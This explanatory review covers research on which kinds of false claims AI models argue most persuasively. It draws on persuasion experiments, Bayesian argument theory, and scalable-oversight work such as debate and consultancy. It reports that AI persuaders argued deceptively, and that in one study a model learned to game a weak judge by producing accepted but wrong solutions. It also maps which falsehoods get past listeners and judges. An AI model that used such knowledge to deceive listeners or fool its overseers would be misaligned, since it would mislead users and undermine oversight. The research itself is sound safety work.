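# Which kinds of false claims are easiest for an AI to argue convincingly

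## What makes a false claim easy or hard to argue, and how is that measured?

Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can argue for almost any position a user gives them, true or false. In recent years, psychologists and computer scientists have measured how often these arguments persuade people, and the results depend partly on the false claim. Persuading someone that NASA faked the moon landings is a different task from persuading them that a Norwegian painter made a nonexistent picture, or that a wrong piece of arithmetic is right. The difference matters for AI safety as well as psychology, because several plans for supervising advanced AI have a person or a weaker AI system judge a stronger one's arguments. The persuader is the AI or person who argues for an assigned answer. The listener is the person whose belief the persuader tries to change, called the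 judge when the task is to decide a debate.

### Kinds of false claim

A popular misconception is a false claim that many people already believe or have often heard. For example, one of the 30 two-choice questions in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) included the claim that sinks drain clockwise in the southern hemisphere and counterclockwise in the northern. A novel error is a false claim the listener has not heard before, such as an invented name or event. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) asked quiz takers which painting made Edvard Munch famous, and the choices included *The Scream* and a nonexistent painting called "The Ballet of the Swan".

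An unverifiable claim is one the listener cannot check when the persuader makes it. For example, the same quiz takers had to say whether it would rain in Phoenix on a coming day, which nobody could look up yet. Other claims can never be checked, such as one about what a long-dead stranger was thinking one morning. Unverifiable claims don't quite fit with the other kinds of false claims, since some of them turn out to be true.

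A technical falsehood contains an error that only specialist knowledge or careful calculation reveals. For example, if a sourdough starter doubles in size every day and fills its jar on day 10, the jar was half full on day 9, although day 5 is the tempting answer.

A half-truth is a set of true statements selected or arranged to suggest a false conclusion. A seller who mentions a car's single owner, service record and new tyres, but leaves out the crash, has said nothing untrue. Half-truths are a way of supporting a claim, so a persuader can use them to defend any of the other kinds of false claim.

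The categories overlap. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to show a goat and offers a switch. The belief that switching makes no difference is a popular misconception, and it is also a technical falsehood because it takes some probability theory to see that switching raises the chance of winning from one in three to two in three. The category can also depend on the listener. Liu and colleagues used the claim that the CIA installed Kim Jong-Un as North Korea's leader, which some people have heard before but which is probably a novel error to most.

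### What separates them

A false claim can be plausible without being familiar. A listener is unlikely to have heard that the capital of Vanuatu is "Port Alba" (it is Port Vila) or that the best-selling author of all time is "Jack F. Kennedy", two invented answers from the same quiz, but only the first sounds right. Experimenters can measure plausibility by asking people the question before anyone argues about it. When Jones and colleagues gave their questions to 90 students with no adviser present, 81% chose the false answer about what happens to a pool's water level when someone moves a rock from a floating canoe into the water (it actually falls). Only 12% chose the false answer about whether a lottery player is more likely to win or to die on the drive to buy the ticket.

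Whether a listener can check a claim depends on who the listener is and what the rules allow. Liu and colleagues banned web searches, which would have settled the Munch question in seconds. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) asked judges questions about short stories that only the persuaders could read. Results from these studies apply to listeners who cannot or do not look things up.

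False claims also differ in how much true evidence seems to support them. The CIA did once test LSD on unwitting citizens, and a listener who knows that may find a false story about another secret programme easier to believe. No similar evidence supports the claim that the jar is half full on day 5. When Jones and colleagues told GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model since retired, to defend that answer, it abandoned it in 54% of conversations. On 11 of their 30 questions, no AI persuader ever abandoned its assigned answer. Jones and colleagues suggest that some false positions are harder than others to maintain coherently.

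The listener's confidence may matter as much as any of the properties of the claim described above. In the same experiments, each extra ten points of confidence in the starting answer cut the odds of persuasion by nearly a fifth.

These properties tend to occur together, which makes the evidence hard to interpret. A popular misconception is familiar, plausible and often confidently held, so it is hard to tell which of the three explains a finding about misconceptions. Few experimenters have varied one property while holding the others constant. Most conclusions about kinds of false claim are therefore inferred from studies designed for another purpose.

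### The usual experiment

In the basic design, researchers record what a listener believes, have a persuader argue for an assigned answer, and then record the belief again. The AI company Anthropic did this in 2024 with written arguments. Most later experiments use live conversation.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, give a clear example. In their first study 1,092 participants each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The average was 55. A version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, with nearly all its safeguards trained away, then argued for the theory or against it, at random. Belief rose by 13.6 points among those who heard the case for and fell by 12.1 among those who heard the case against. (The researchers afterwards told participants about any deception and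 had the AI correct its false statements.)

Those two figures are belief shifts, meaning the change in a listener's belief from before the argument to after it. The experiment deliberately used unsure listeners because committed believers and sceptics differ in many ways besides the belief itself. Talking sceptics into a theory and believers out of it would therefore mean comparing two kinds of people. Listeners who start near the middle of the scale also have about as much room to move up as down.

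Quizzes with fixed answers allow a simpler measure, the compliance rate, which is the share of cases in which the listener ends up giving the persuader's answer. Most of the measure's problems arise because it also counts listeners who would have given that answer anyway.

Suppose 60% of a group believe false claim A and 20% believe false claim B. A persuader argues for each, and belief in A rises to 70% while belief in B rises to 50%. A has the higher compliance rate because more people now believe it, but its belief rose by only 10 percentage points, compared with 30 for B. The final figures show how widespread each falsehood is, while the shifts show what the arguments achieved. Measured by the shifts, the persuader argued B far more effectively.

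Shifts can also mislead, because a claim that nearly everyone already accepts can hardly show a large one, however good the argument. Claim A began with 40 points of room to rise, and claim B with 80. If the persuader had raised A to 80%, the shift would have been 20 points, smaller than B's 30, yet half of A's doubters would have changed their minds, compared with three-eighths of B's. Jones and colleagues ran into this limit in one of their experiments, on questions that listeners had answered with high confidence. When the AI argued against the listener's answer, confidence moved 53 points in the AI's direction. When it argued for the listener's answer, confidence in that answer fell 8 points, presumably because there was little room left to rise.

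### Controls and baselines

People also change their answers for reasons unrelated to the persuader, such as thinking again or guessing differently the second time. If belief in claim B would have risen from 20% to 28% among people who merely reconsidered it, the argument accounts for only 22 of the 30 points.

A control group supplies that missing figure, but what it rules out depends on what its members do. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), an experiment on spoken conversations about feminism, control participants recorded a short statement of their own views, which separates the AI's influence from the effect of thinking about the issue. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), control participants chatted with the AI about travel. Half of that experiment's topics concerned chatbots, so using one might in itself have changed people's opinions. Costello and colleagues ran no such group because earlier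 studies with their method had found almost no change among people who discussed something unrelated with the AI.

Jones and colleagues calculated a chance baseline instead. They assumed that a listener would switch to the persuader's answer by luck with probability (1 − *c*)/2, where *c* is the listener's confidence in the first answer, from 0 to 1. This probability falls from one half for a listener with no idea to zero for one who is certain. Their first experiment ended with a question each listener felt especially unsure about, so the baseline there averaged 40%. The AI succeeded 79% of the time on that question, which is still impressive, but much less so when compared with the baseline.

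Comparisons between true and false claims need the same care, because the results vary with how confident listeners were. The truth advantage is how much more often a persuader succeeds when arguing for the true answer than for the false one. Jones and colleagues pooled the conversations in which the AI's record gave listeners no clue, and counted only listeners who began by disagreeing with the AI. The success rate was 81% for true answers and 71% for false ones, an advantage of ten percentage points. Their model estimates an advantage of about one point for listeners who were 50% confident and about 17 points for those who were 90% confident.

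The quiz by Liu and colleagues shows how much the conclusion can depend on the measure. Listeners complied with the AI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 88.6% of the time when it argued for the right answer and 45.7% when it argued for the wrong one, a large advantage for honest argument. But people who took the quiz alone already got 70.2% of the questions right. Compared with that baseline, honest argument raised accuracy by 12.2 points and deceptive argument lowered it by 15.1, so deception changed slightly more answers. Honest argument could have raised accuracy by at most 29.8 points, though, while deception could have lowered it by as much as 70.2. As a share of the possible change, honest argument achieved about 41% and deception about 22%. All three calculations are valid, so a claim that true or false arguments were more persuasive is hard to interpret without knowing which one it uses.

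### Debate and consultancy

Debate is a method of overseeing AI in which two systems argue for opposing answers before a judge who knows less than they do. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). In their example, one system recommends a holiday in Alaska and the other recommends Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge does not need to know about passports in advance, because each side has a reason to bring up what the other left out. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which the paper treats as a question for experiment. Some researchers also use "debate" for a different technique, in which groups of models discuss a question and then vote. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward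 Stronger Models* (2026) distinguishes the two.

In consultancy, the comparison method, a single AI argues for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge may question it but hears from no opponent. Michael and colleagues introduced it with the consultant assigned the wrong answer half the time, as a worst-case model of training an AI on human approval. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) notes that this even split probably makes consultancy an easy baseline to beat, since real systems are not wrong half the time. Still, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out, a person deciding whether to accept one chatbot's answer is in much the same position as the judge. So are the listeners in most persuasion experiments.

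Oversight researchers care which false claims can be argued convincingly because a judge's verdicts can be used as training data. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on mathematics problems and rewarded it whenever a weaker model, acting as judge, accepted its solution. Without an opponent, the reward kept rising while the share of correct answers fell. The model had learned to produce wrong solutions that its judge would accept, a failure known as reward hacking. When the researchers added a critic that argued against each solution, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. They did not compare kinds of false claims. But if training reinforces whatever a judge wrongly accepts, one kind of error that the judge reliably misses could do more damage than a modest error rate spread across all kinds.

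Today's models are mostly truthful, so a judge who believed everything they said would score well without overseeing anything. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) therefore proposes scoring an oversight method by how much more reward an AI earns for arguing the true answer than the false one, which is a form of truth advantage. Judges' prior beliefs also matter. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose scientific and technological topics outside their judges' expertise and asked for an answer both before and after the debate. The human judges were right 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% afterwards, an improvement that would have been missed from the final score alone, which is only slightly better than a coin toss.

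## What does research on argument predict?

The same argument can change one listener's belief a lot and another's hardly at all. Some psychologists explain this with a formula from probability theory for how much an argument should change a belief. Others study how people guard against deception, or what listeners rely on when they are not thinking hard. All three approaches can be used to predict which false claims are easiest to argue.

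### The Bayesian account

Hahn and Oaksford (*The rationality of informal argumentation*, 2007) used Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising beliefs in light of new evidence, to measure the strength of everyday arguments. Logic is little help with this. For example, "God exists, because God exists" is logically valid, since the conclusion must be true if the premise is, but it gives nobody a reason to change their mind.

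The theorem is simplest when written in odds. A claim with an 80% chance of being true has odds of 4 to 1, or just 4. To find the listener's odds after hearing some evidence, multiply the odds beforehand by a number called the likelihood ratio:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose someone argues that a neighbour is on holiday because the house has been dark for three nights. If the listener thinks three dark nights are 90% likely when the neighbour is away and 18% likely otherwise, the ratio is 5. A ratio of 1 means the evidence is equally likely either way, so it shouldn't change the listener's belief in the claim.

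An argument with a ratio of 5 has quite different effects on claims that start at different levels of belief:

| Belief before | Odds before | Odds after | Belief after | Belief shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.02 | 0.10 | 9% | 7 points |
| 40% | 0.67 | 3.33 | 77% | 37 points |
| 80% | 4 | 20 | 95% | 15 points |

The shift is largest for claims of middling plausibility. With a ratio of 5, it peaks at a starting belief of 31%, which rises to 69%. In general, the peak is at 1/(1 + √*r*), where *r* is the ratio, so stronger arguments work best on less plausible claims. If listeners have to choose between two answers, only those who began between about 17% and 50% will switch to the persuader's. The argument therefore doesn't change listeners' answers on the claim at 2%, which they still reject, or the claim at 80%, which they already accepted. This is one reason why confident listeners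 are harder to win over.

Hahn and Oaksford (2006), in *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength*, distinguish how convinced a listener ends up from the argument's force, which is how much it changed the listener's belief. Two people with very different initial beliefs can agree about the likelihood ratio and still disagree about the claim. If someone puts the claim's probability at 0% or 100%, no evidence will change their belief.

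The ratio also depends on what the listener knows. In film of the moon landings, the American flag seems to wave. A listener who thinks only wind can move a flag will take this as strong evidence that the landings were faked. A listener who knows that the astronauts were twisting the pole, and that a rod held the flag out, will give it a ratio close to 1. Both are reasoning correctly from what they believe, so a false claim can persuade a rational listener who lacks a relevant fact.

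Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005) tested whether people respond to arguments this way in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*. They had 73 students and staff read short dialogues on topics such as privatising public transport, and rate from 0 to 10 how convinced one of the characters should now be. Ratings averaged 5.58 when the evidence came from a reliable source, such as a research body, and 3.21 when it came from a poor one, such as passers-by interviewed on television. They averaged 4.47 when the character had been "fairly convinced" beforehand and 4.32 when the character had "sort of believed" the claim. Both differences were in the predicted direction, but the second was tiny, perhaps because the two phrases describe nearly the same starting belief. Participants were also judging a fictional character's beliefs rather than reporting their own.

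### When nobody has disproved it

"Ghosts exist, because nobody has proved that they don't" is a textbook fallacy, the argument from ignorance. Yet doctors rely on arguments that also draw on a lack of evidence, such as "this drug is safe, because no one has found any side effects". *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance* (Oaksford and Hahn, 2004) proposes that the two arguments differ in their probabilities rather than their form.

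Suppose drug trials flag 90% of toxic drugs and wrongly flag 5% of safe ones. A clean result then has a 95% chance if the drug is safe and a 10% chance if it is toxic, which gives a likelihood ratio of 9.5 in favour of safety. A flag is stronger evidence of toxicity, with a ratio of 18. Participants in the dialogue experiment likewise found positive evidence slightly more convincing than negative evidence (4.53 against 4.27). No comparable test exists for ghosts, so nobody would have disproved them whether or not they existed. The lack of disproof therefore has a ratio of about 1 and is worthless as an argument that they exist.

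What a record leaves out can also be informative if the record is complete. If a railway timetable does not list a stop at Hatfield, the train doesn't stop there. In a second experiment by Hahn and colleagues, 72 students rated arguments that a claim was true because a record did not contradict it. The average rating was 3.36 out of 10 across four topics, but 6.16 when the record was a library catalogue and the question was whether a book was on the shelf. The students evidently did not treat this form of argument as worthless in itself.

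An argument from ignorance misleads when the listener wrongly assumes that someone has looked for contrary evidence, or that looking would have settled the matter. One check is whether anyone would have found out by now if the claim were false. For many unverifiable claims the answer is no, so the lack of a refutation is not evidence for them. Some philosophers object instead that arguing that ghosts exist because nobody has disproved them shifts the burden of proof onto the sceptic. Hahn and colleagues reply that this objection only labels the argument as weak, since a lack of contrary evidence is sometimes a good reason to believe a claim.

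Listeners can apply the same reasoning to their own memories. An art historian who has never heard of Munch's "The Ballet of the Swan" has good evidence that no such painting is famous, because a specialist knows nearly all the famous paintings. A casual quiz taker who has never heard of it has much weaker evidence. The Bayesian account therefore implies that novel errors are easier to defend to people who know little about the subject, even when the errors contradict nothing that either listener knows.

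### When an expert vouches for it

Most people need to rely on authority, though textbooks have also treated appeals to it as fallacies. For example, a patient who accepts a doctor's advice has usually not read the clinical trials. *The Appeal to Expert Opinion* (Harris, Hahn and colleagues, 2015) presents a Bayesian model in which the strength of such an appeal depends on the expert's expertise and trustworthiness. Participants' ratings in two experiments broadly matched the model's predictions.

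A simpler model, by the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, shows how a claim can also affect its source's credibility. In the model, a reliable source always reports the truth, and an unreliable one in effect tosses a coin. If a listener thinks a source has a two-thirds chance of being reliable, they should expect it to assert a true claim five times in six and a false one once in six, so its assertion has a likelihood ratio of 5. If the source asserts something the listener thought 2% likely, the listener's belief in the claim rises to 9%, as in the table, but their estimate that the source is reliable falls from 67% to 7%. If the claim had seemed 80% likely, that estimate would have risen to 76%. A far-fetched falsehood is thus hard to argue, and asserting it also reduces the credibility that the persuader needs for the next statement.

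*The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) tested how a source's reliability affects belief in a claim, and how the claim affects the source's perceived reliability. In one example, either a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict recommended either plenty to drink or valium for a cough. Across six such topics, a reliable source raised belief in the claim by 1.84 points on an 11-point scale, and an unreliable one lowered it by 0.72. Unexpected claims cut the source's perceived reliability by 1.12 points, while expected ones raised it by 0.45. When the researchers repeated the experiments with a different group, all the effects reappeared clearly except the drop from unexpected claims, which shrank to 0.2 points and may have been zero. Even the original 1.12-point drop is far smaller than the one in the worked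 example.

Appeals to authority mislead when the expert knows little about the question or would have given the same answer regardless. An AI that has to defend an answer chosen by coin toss is an extreme case of the latter. However much the AI knows, its endorsement is equally likely whether the answer is true or false (a likelihood ratio of 1), so a listener who knows about the coin toss should judge only the AI's reasons. A listener who thinks the AI is giving its honest opinion can reasonably count that opinion as evidence, but will be misled half the time.

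### Checking claims against what you know

The Bayesian account describes how far beliefs should move, but not the mental processes by which listeners evaluate what they hear. In *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010), Sperber, Clément and colleagues propose that people have mental mechanisms for avoiding misinformation. They argue that communication would hardly be so common if it usually left listeners worse off, so people must be fairly good at deciding whom and what to believe. Hugo Mercier, a co-author, later made the case at book length in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020).

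On this view, listeners check the content of a claim as well as its source. Understanding a sentence already brings some related beliefs to mind, so noticing a conflict with them takes little extra effort. Someone who believes that Gil is a doctor and hears that Gil is 22 will sense a problem, because medical training takes years, and must then doubt either the speaker or the earlier belief. But only a small part of what listeners know comes to mind each time, so they can fail to notice that a claim is false even when they know enough to refute it.

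A speaker can get past these defences by giving reasons. In an example from the paper, Andy doubts Barbara's claim that their friend Steve has a girlfriend, so she points out that Steve keeps visiting New York. Andy can accept that Steve makes these visits and consider what they suggest. Sperber and colleagues think that reasoning exists largely to help speakers convince doubtful listeners and to help listeners tell good arguments from bad.

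The psychologist Daniel Gilbert had argued that listeners are more gullible, accepting every statement at first and rejecting some afterwards. In one of his experiments, people read invented definitions such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. When a distraction interrupted the signal "false", they tended to remember the statement as true. Sperber and colleagues object that the participants had no reason to care what a Monishna was. When other researchers later used statements whose falsity would matter more, such as "Patrick is a good father", the automatic acceptance disappeared.

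### What inattentive listeners do

In dual-process theories of persuasion, what persuades listeners depends on how much effort they put into thinking about the message. In the best known of these, Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's Elaboration Likelihood Model, listeners who are willing and able to think about an issue weigh the arguments, while others rely on surface cues, such as who is speaking or how long and fluent the message is. In a classic experiment that Collins and colleagues describe, the source's reliability determined how persuasive a message was when the topic hardly affected the listeners, but the quality of the arguments determined it when the topic affected them personally.

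The model differs from epistemic vigilance in emphasis, since Sperber and colleagues also expect listeners to do little checking of claims that don't matter to them. The two routes also overlap. Later versions of the model allow attentive listeners to treat a source as evidence, and Collins and colleagues cite experiments in which participants responded to both source and content even though the scenarios were fictional and the participants had nothing at stake.

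### Predictions for the four kinds of false claim

Applied to the four kinds of claim, the theories suggest the following. These are inferences, and the researchers did not test them.

| Kind of claim | Bayesian account | Epistemic vigilance | Dual-process theories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular misconception | High final belief but often a modest shift, because many listeners are already convinced | Little resistance, because it fits what many listeners believe | Easy with inattentive listeners, if familiarity serves as a cue |
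| Unverifiable claim | Depends on how plausible it was to begin with | Depends largely on trust in the speaker, because listeners have little to check it against | Even attentive listeners may fall back on cues |
| Technical falsehood | As persuasive as a sound argument to anyone who cannot see the error | Succeeds unless it conflicts with something the listener has in mind | Effort is no help without the necessary knowledge, so cues decide |
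| Novel error | Large shift if moderately plausible, small if far-fetched | Succeeds if it seems to fit what the listener knows; if far-fetched, it also costs the speaker trust | Depends on how authoritative and fluent the speaker seems |

The theories agree that a far-fetched invention should be hard to defend to an attentive listener, and that a technical falsehood should be easy to defend to someone without the relevant training. They disagree more about misconceptions. Suppose that listeners give a misconception and a plausible invention the same 40% chance of being true, and then hear equally strong arguments for each. On the Bayesian account both should rise equally. If familiarity also works as a cue during the argument, the misconception should rise further. (Repetition can make statements seem truer, which complicates the comparison because it may already have raised the starting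 belief.)

The theories disagree in a different way about unverifiable claims. Speakers have less reason to be careful or honest when nobody can check what they say, so a Bayesian listener should give their word less weight, and a vigilant one should look harder at their motives. An inattentive listener who relies on fluency would do neither. If dual-process theories are right about such listeners, unverifiable claims should remain almost as persuasive when the speaker has an obvious motive to mislead.

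The vigilance and dual-process views both predict that paying listeners for correct answers will help them reject a misconception whose flaw they could spot with a little thought. They predict a much smaller benefit for a technical falsehood, because effort cannot replace missing knowledge. The Bayesian formula has no term for effort, but a listener who thinks harder might well arrive at a different likelihood ratio.

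The theories also make different predictions about padding. If a persuader adds ten irrelevant sentences to an argument, the Bayesian account gives each a likelihood ratio of 1, so belief should not change. On a dual-process view, the longer version should persuade inattentive listeners more. A vigilant listener would have more statements to check, and might trust the speaker less after finding a bad one. If the padding worked, a defender of the Bayesian account could answer that long arguments usually contain more evidence, so length itself deserves a ratio above 1.

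### Can the Bayesian account be wrong?

The main objection to the account is that its supporters can choose the numbers after seeing the result. In the experiment by Costello and colleagues, for example, an AI arguing for conspiracy theories raised average belief from about 55 to about 69 out of 100. If those ratings are probabilities, the AI's case had a likelihood ratio of about 1.8. But that ratio is calculated from the belief shift, so it cannot explain the shift, and any other result would also have given a ratio.

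Bowers and Davis, in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience*, argued that researchers who use Bayesian theories of the mind have so much freedom in choosing starting beliefs and likelihoods that they can present almost any behaviour as optimal. Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012), in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, replied that Bowers and Davis were confusing a framework with the models people build in it. They argued that observations can refute a particular Bayesian model, but that no single experiment could refute the whole framework, just as none could refute the theory of evolution. They added that rival approaches are just as flexible and make their assumptions less explicit. Bowers and Davis (2012) were unpersuaded, because a different set of starting beliefs and likelihoods might fit the same data equally well.

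Researchers who study argument can give a better reply by measuring the numbers separately. *Rational argument, rational inference*, a review by proponents of the account, describes an experiment by Harris, Hsu and Madsen on arguments of the form "this policy is bad, because Hitler had the same one". Participants rated such arguments on five topics, then estimated what share of bad policies and what share of good ones Hitler had been responsible for. Those two estimates give a likelihood ratio directly, and without any fitting they predicted 92% of the variation in average ratings between the topics. That is impressive, but there were only five topics, and participants may have chosen estimates to match the ratings they had just given.

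A second experiment in the review avoids that problem. Harris and Hahn showed participants maps of a city divided into 100 squares, shaded to show where different witnesses thought a body might be. The overlaps between the shaded areas determined the probabilities, and the Bayesian model predicted 91% of the variation in people's judgements. A model in which people average the evidence did much worse. The Bayesian account can therefore make predictions that could prove wrong, at least in tasks as well defined as this one.

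An AI persuader's argument has no shaded squares, but researchers could still test the account by estimating the ratio in one group of listeners and using it to predict the shift in another. If the conspiracy arguments have a ratio of 1.8 for people who start at 55%, they should move someone who starts at 20% to about 31%. A much larger or smaller shift would count against the account, unless sceptics also saw the evidence differently. To rule that out, the experimenters would have to ask both groups, before measuring any change in belief, how likely such evidence would be if the theory were false.

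## Is the truth easier to argue than a falsehood?

None of these theories implies that a claim is more persuasive just because it is true. On the Bayesian account, a true claim is easier to argue only if the evidence for it is better and the listener can tell that it is.

### What people expect

Most people think a true statement is more likely to be believed than a lie. In *Why Don't People Lie More?*, Gneezy and Serra-Garcia (2025) asked 1,011 Americans about everyday exchanges in which someone says the same words either truthfully or as a lie. When a car seller says that no dog has travelled in the car, 46% thought the buyer would believe it if it was true, and 27% if it was a lie. When a dinner guest praises the food, the figures were 98% and 71%.

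To test whether the truth has this edge, the researchers had 100 students each record two 30-second videos. One described a story from the front page of the *New York Times* and the other a story the student had made up. Each video could earn the student $10 if a viewer believed it was real news. The students expected viewers to believe 67% of the true videos and 51% of the false ones. The 193 viewers, who could earn money by guessing correctly, believed 56% of the true videos and 52% of the false ones. The truth advantage was about 4 percentage points, compared with the 16 the students had expected. Students who expected their true video to do well were right slightly more often than chance, but their predictions about their false videos were unrelated to how those videos did.

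Gneezy and Serra-Garcia think this mistake helps keep people honest. They let another 276 students choose whether to lie or tell the truth in a video. When a believed lie paid $20 and a believed truth paid $10, 67% chose the truth. When the students would get the same sums whether or not anyone believed them, only 18% did. But the mistaken belief can explain only a small part of that difference. Based on the first group's expectations, a lie would earn $10.20 on average (51% of $20) and the truth $6.70, an advantage of $3.50 for lying. That advantage would have been $4.80 with accurate expectations and $10 with guaranteed payment, so most of the change comes from the risk of not being paid. Gneezy and Serra-Garcia also have to assume some dislike of lying to explain the students' choices.

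The listeners in the experiments by Jones and colleagues could question the persuader, and some of them knew the answer, whereas a viewer can't question a video and probably knows nothing about an invented news story.

### Four experiments with AI advisers

Jones and colleagues ran four experiments, with 3,563 conversations in all. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, which covered physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. One question was which way a helium balloon moves inside a car that accelerates forwards (the answer is forwards). They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. The adviser had to defend an assigned answer and was allowed to lie. Participants knew only that the adviser "may not always be correct".

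The researchers also varied the adviser's record by having it defend only true answers, only false ones, or two of each over the first four conversations. Listeners learned the correct answer after every conversation in the first experiment but never in the second. The third experiment compared conversations with one-line hints, and the fourth compared an AI with human persuaders. The first three experiments used GPT-4.5 with undergraduates, and the fourth used GPT-5 with adults recruited online.

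Jones and colleagues found that the AI had a ten-point advantage when arguing for the truth (81% against 71%). This comparison uses 677 conversations with listeners who disagreed with the AI. It includes only each listener's first conversation, when the AI had no record yet, and the final conversations in the three experiments where the AI's record did not affect whether it was assigned a true or false claim. Other conversations were left out because an adviser that has been right four times in a row may succeed because of its record rather than its argument.

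The average combines a large advantage for true answers with a small one. In the first conversations, which were about questions that listeners had answered with around 90% confidence, the AI succeeded 82% of the time with true answers and 60% with false ones. In the final conversations, where confidence averaged 47%, the figures were 81% and 78%. The researchers had predicted a truth advantage on the final question of the first experiment, which the listener felt especially unsure about. They found success rates of 76% for true answers and 82% for false ones, a difference that could easily be chance.

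### Who resists a false argument

When an AI disagrees with a listener about a two-choice question, it defends the truth if the listener is wrong and a falsehood if the listener is right. The truth advantage here is therefore a comparison between listeners who started out wrong and listeners who started out right. The statistical model fitted by Jones and colleagues gives these estimates of how often the AI succeeds:

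| Listener's first answer | Answer the AI defends | Success at 50% confidence | Success at 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | True | 83% | 77% |
| Right | False | 82% | 60% |
| Truth advantage | | 1 point | 17 points |

People who were right became much harder to persuade as their confidence rose, while confidence made little difference among people who were wrong. The truth advantage at high confidence therefore comes almost entirely from people who were confidently right keeping their answers. The AI's true arguments did slightly worse with confident listeners than with unsure ones.

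On the Bayesian account, two equally confident listeners should change their beliefs by the same amount when they hear equally strong arguments. The confident listeners in these experiments did not, so something besides confidence, most likely knowledge, must have protected the ones who were right. Someone who has worked through the Monty Hall problem can see where an argument against switching goes wrong, but someone who is confidently mistaken has no sound reasons to reject a correct argument. The role of knowledge is an inference, because the experiments did not test what listeners knew beyond their answers.

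Few people had this protection. Listeners gave 21% of their first answers with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those confident answers were wrong, so roughly one answer in nine was both confident and correct. The researchers picked hard questions, and the share is presumably higher for everyday matters. But people tend to consult an AI about things they are unsure of, as Jones and colleagues point out, and unsure listeners were about as easy to persuade of false answers as of true ones. Costello and colleagues deliberately chose unsure listeners for their conspiracy experiment and found roughly the same.

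An older study, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), found that deceptive arguments were more persuasive than honest ones. People rated news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true) before and after reading a short explanation written by GPT-3. Deceptive explanations moved the ratings by 0.3 to 0.4 points more than honest ones did. The researchers suggest that novelty and emotion gave the deceptive explanations their advantage. Another possibility is that honest explanations often told readers what they already thought, and so had less room to change their ratings. Jones and colleagues avoided this problem by counting only listeners who disagreed with the AI.

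### Why conversation matters

True answers might do better simply because they look more plausible. The third experiment by Jones and colleagues gives some evidence against this. Some listeners had no conversation and saw only a message stating which answer the AI thought correct. These are the success rates among listeners who disagreed with the AI and got no feedback:

| | True answer | False answer | Truth advantage |
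|---|---|---|---|
| One-line hint | 25% | 32% | −7 points |
| Conversation | 81% | 48% | 33 points |

When listeners knew only which answer the AI favoured, they were if anything slightly readier to accept the false one. Conversation then raised the success of true answers by 56 points and that of false answers by 16. Jones and colleagues suggest that discussion exposes contradictions and implausible steps in arguments for false answers. According to another AI model's labels of the transcripts, the AI persuaders used mathematics and general principles more often when defending true answers. The labels also show that 94% of the conversations defending false answers contained false statements, which an informed listener could notice.

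The size of this effect is uncertain. The figures in the table come from the first four conversations, during which some listeners heard the AI defend only true answers and others only false ones, so its track record could have affected the results. In the first conversation of this experiment, before the AI had a track record, it succeeded 65% of the time with true answers and 59% with false ones, a gap too small to distinguish from chance. In the first conversation of the second experiment, the figures were 88% and 54%.

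The advantage also varied widely between questions, and it was reversed on a few, including whether 0.999…, with the nines repeating forever, equals 1. It does, and the argument is short, since a third is 0.333… and three times that is 0.999…. Persuaders still did better when they argued that the two numbers differ, presumably because the true answer sounds wrong when a number that starts with a zero looks less than 1.

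### Human persuaders

In the fourth experiment, some listeners talked to another participant instead of GPT-5. On the final question, the human persuaders succeeded 65% of the time with true answers and 33% with false ones, while GPT-5 succeeded 78% and 63% of the time. The truth advantage was 32 points for people and 15 for GPT-5, but the difference between the two was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.27), so arguing for the truth may not help people more than it helps GPT-5. GPT-5 was clearly more persuasive overall, and it did almost as well with false answers as people did with true ones.

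If the difference is real, it might be because a skilled persuader can make a good case for either side, while a weaker one needs the position to be true. Jones and colleagues also consider whether people have trouble arguing for things they think are false. When human persuaders had to argue against their own answer to a question, they succeeded 74% of the time if the assigned answer was true and 26% if it was false. When they argued for their own answer, the figures were 56% and 43%. People did worst when they had answered correctly and then had to defend a falsehood. These percentages are rough because they come from only about 120 conversations split four ways.

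Human persuaders also defended true answers poorly, saying something false in 35% of those conversations, compared with about 5% for GPT-5. One told a listener that Mount Everest isn't even a mile tall. The truth advantage measured in an experiment like this depends partly on how well the persuader understands the true answer.

### When the AI gives up

Some false answers failed because the AI stopped defending them. Across the four experiments, the AI abandoned its position in 8% of the conversations where it had to defend a false answer, and in one of the 1,467 where it had to defend a true one. Among listeners who initially disagreed with the AI, its success rate fell from 71% to 8% when it gave up.

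Nearly half of these concessions came from the sourdough question, where the AI had to argue that the jar was half full on day 5. A starter that doubles daily would then fill the jar on day 6, but the question says the jar is full on day 10, so the AI can't explain its answer without contradicting the question.

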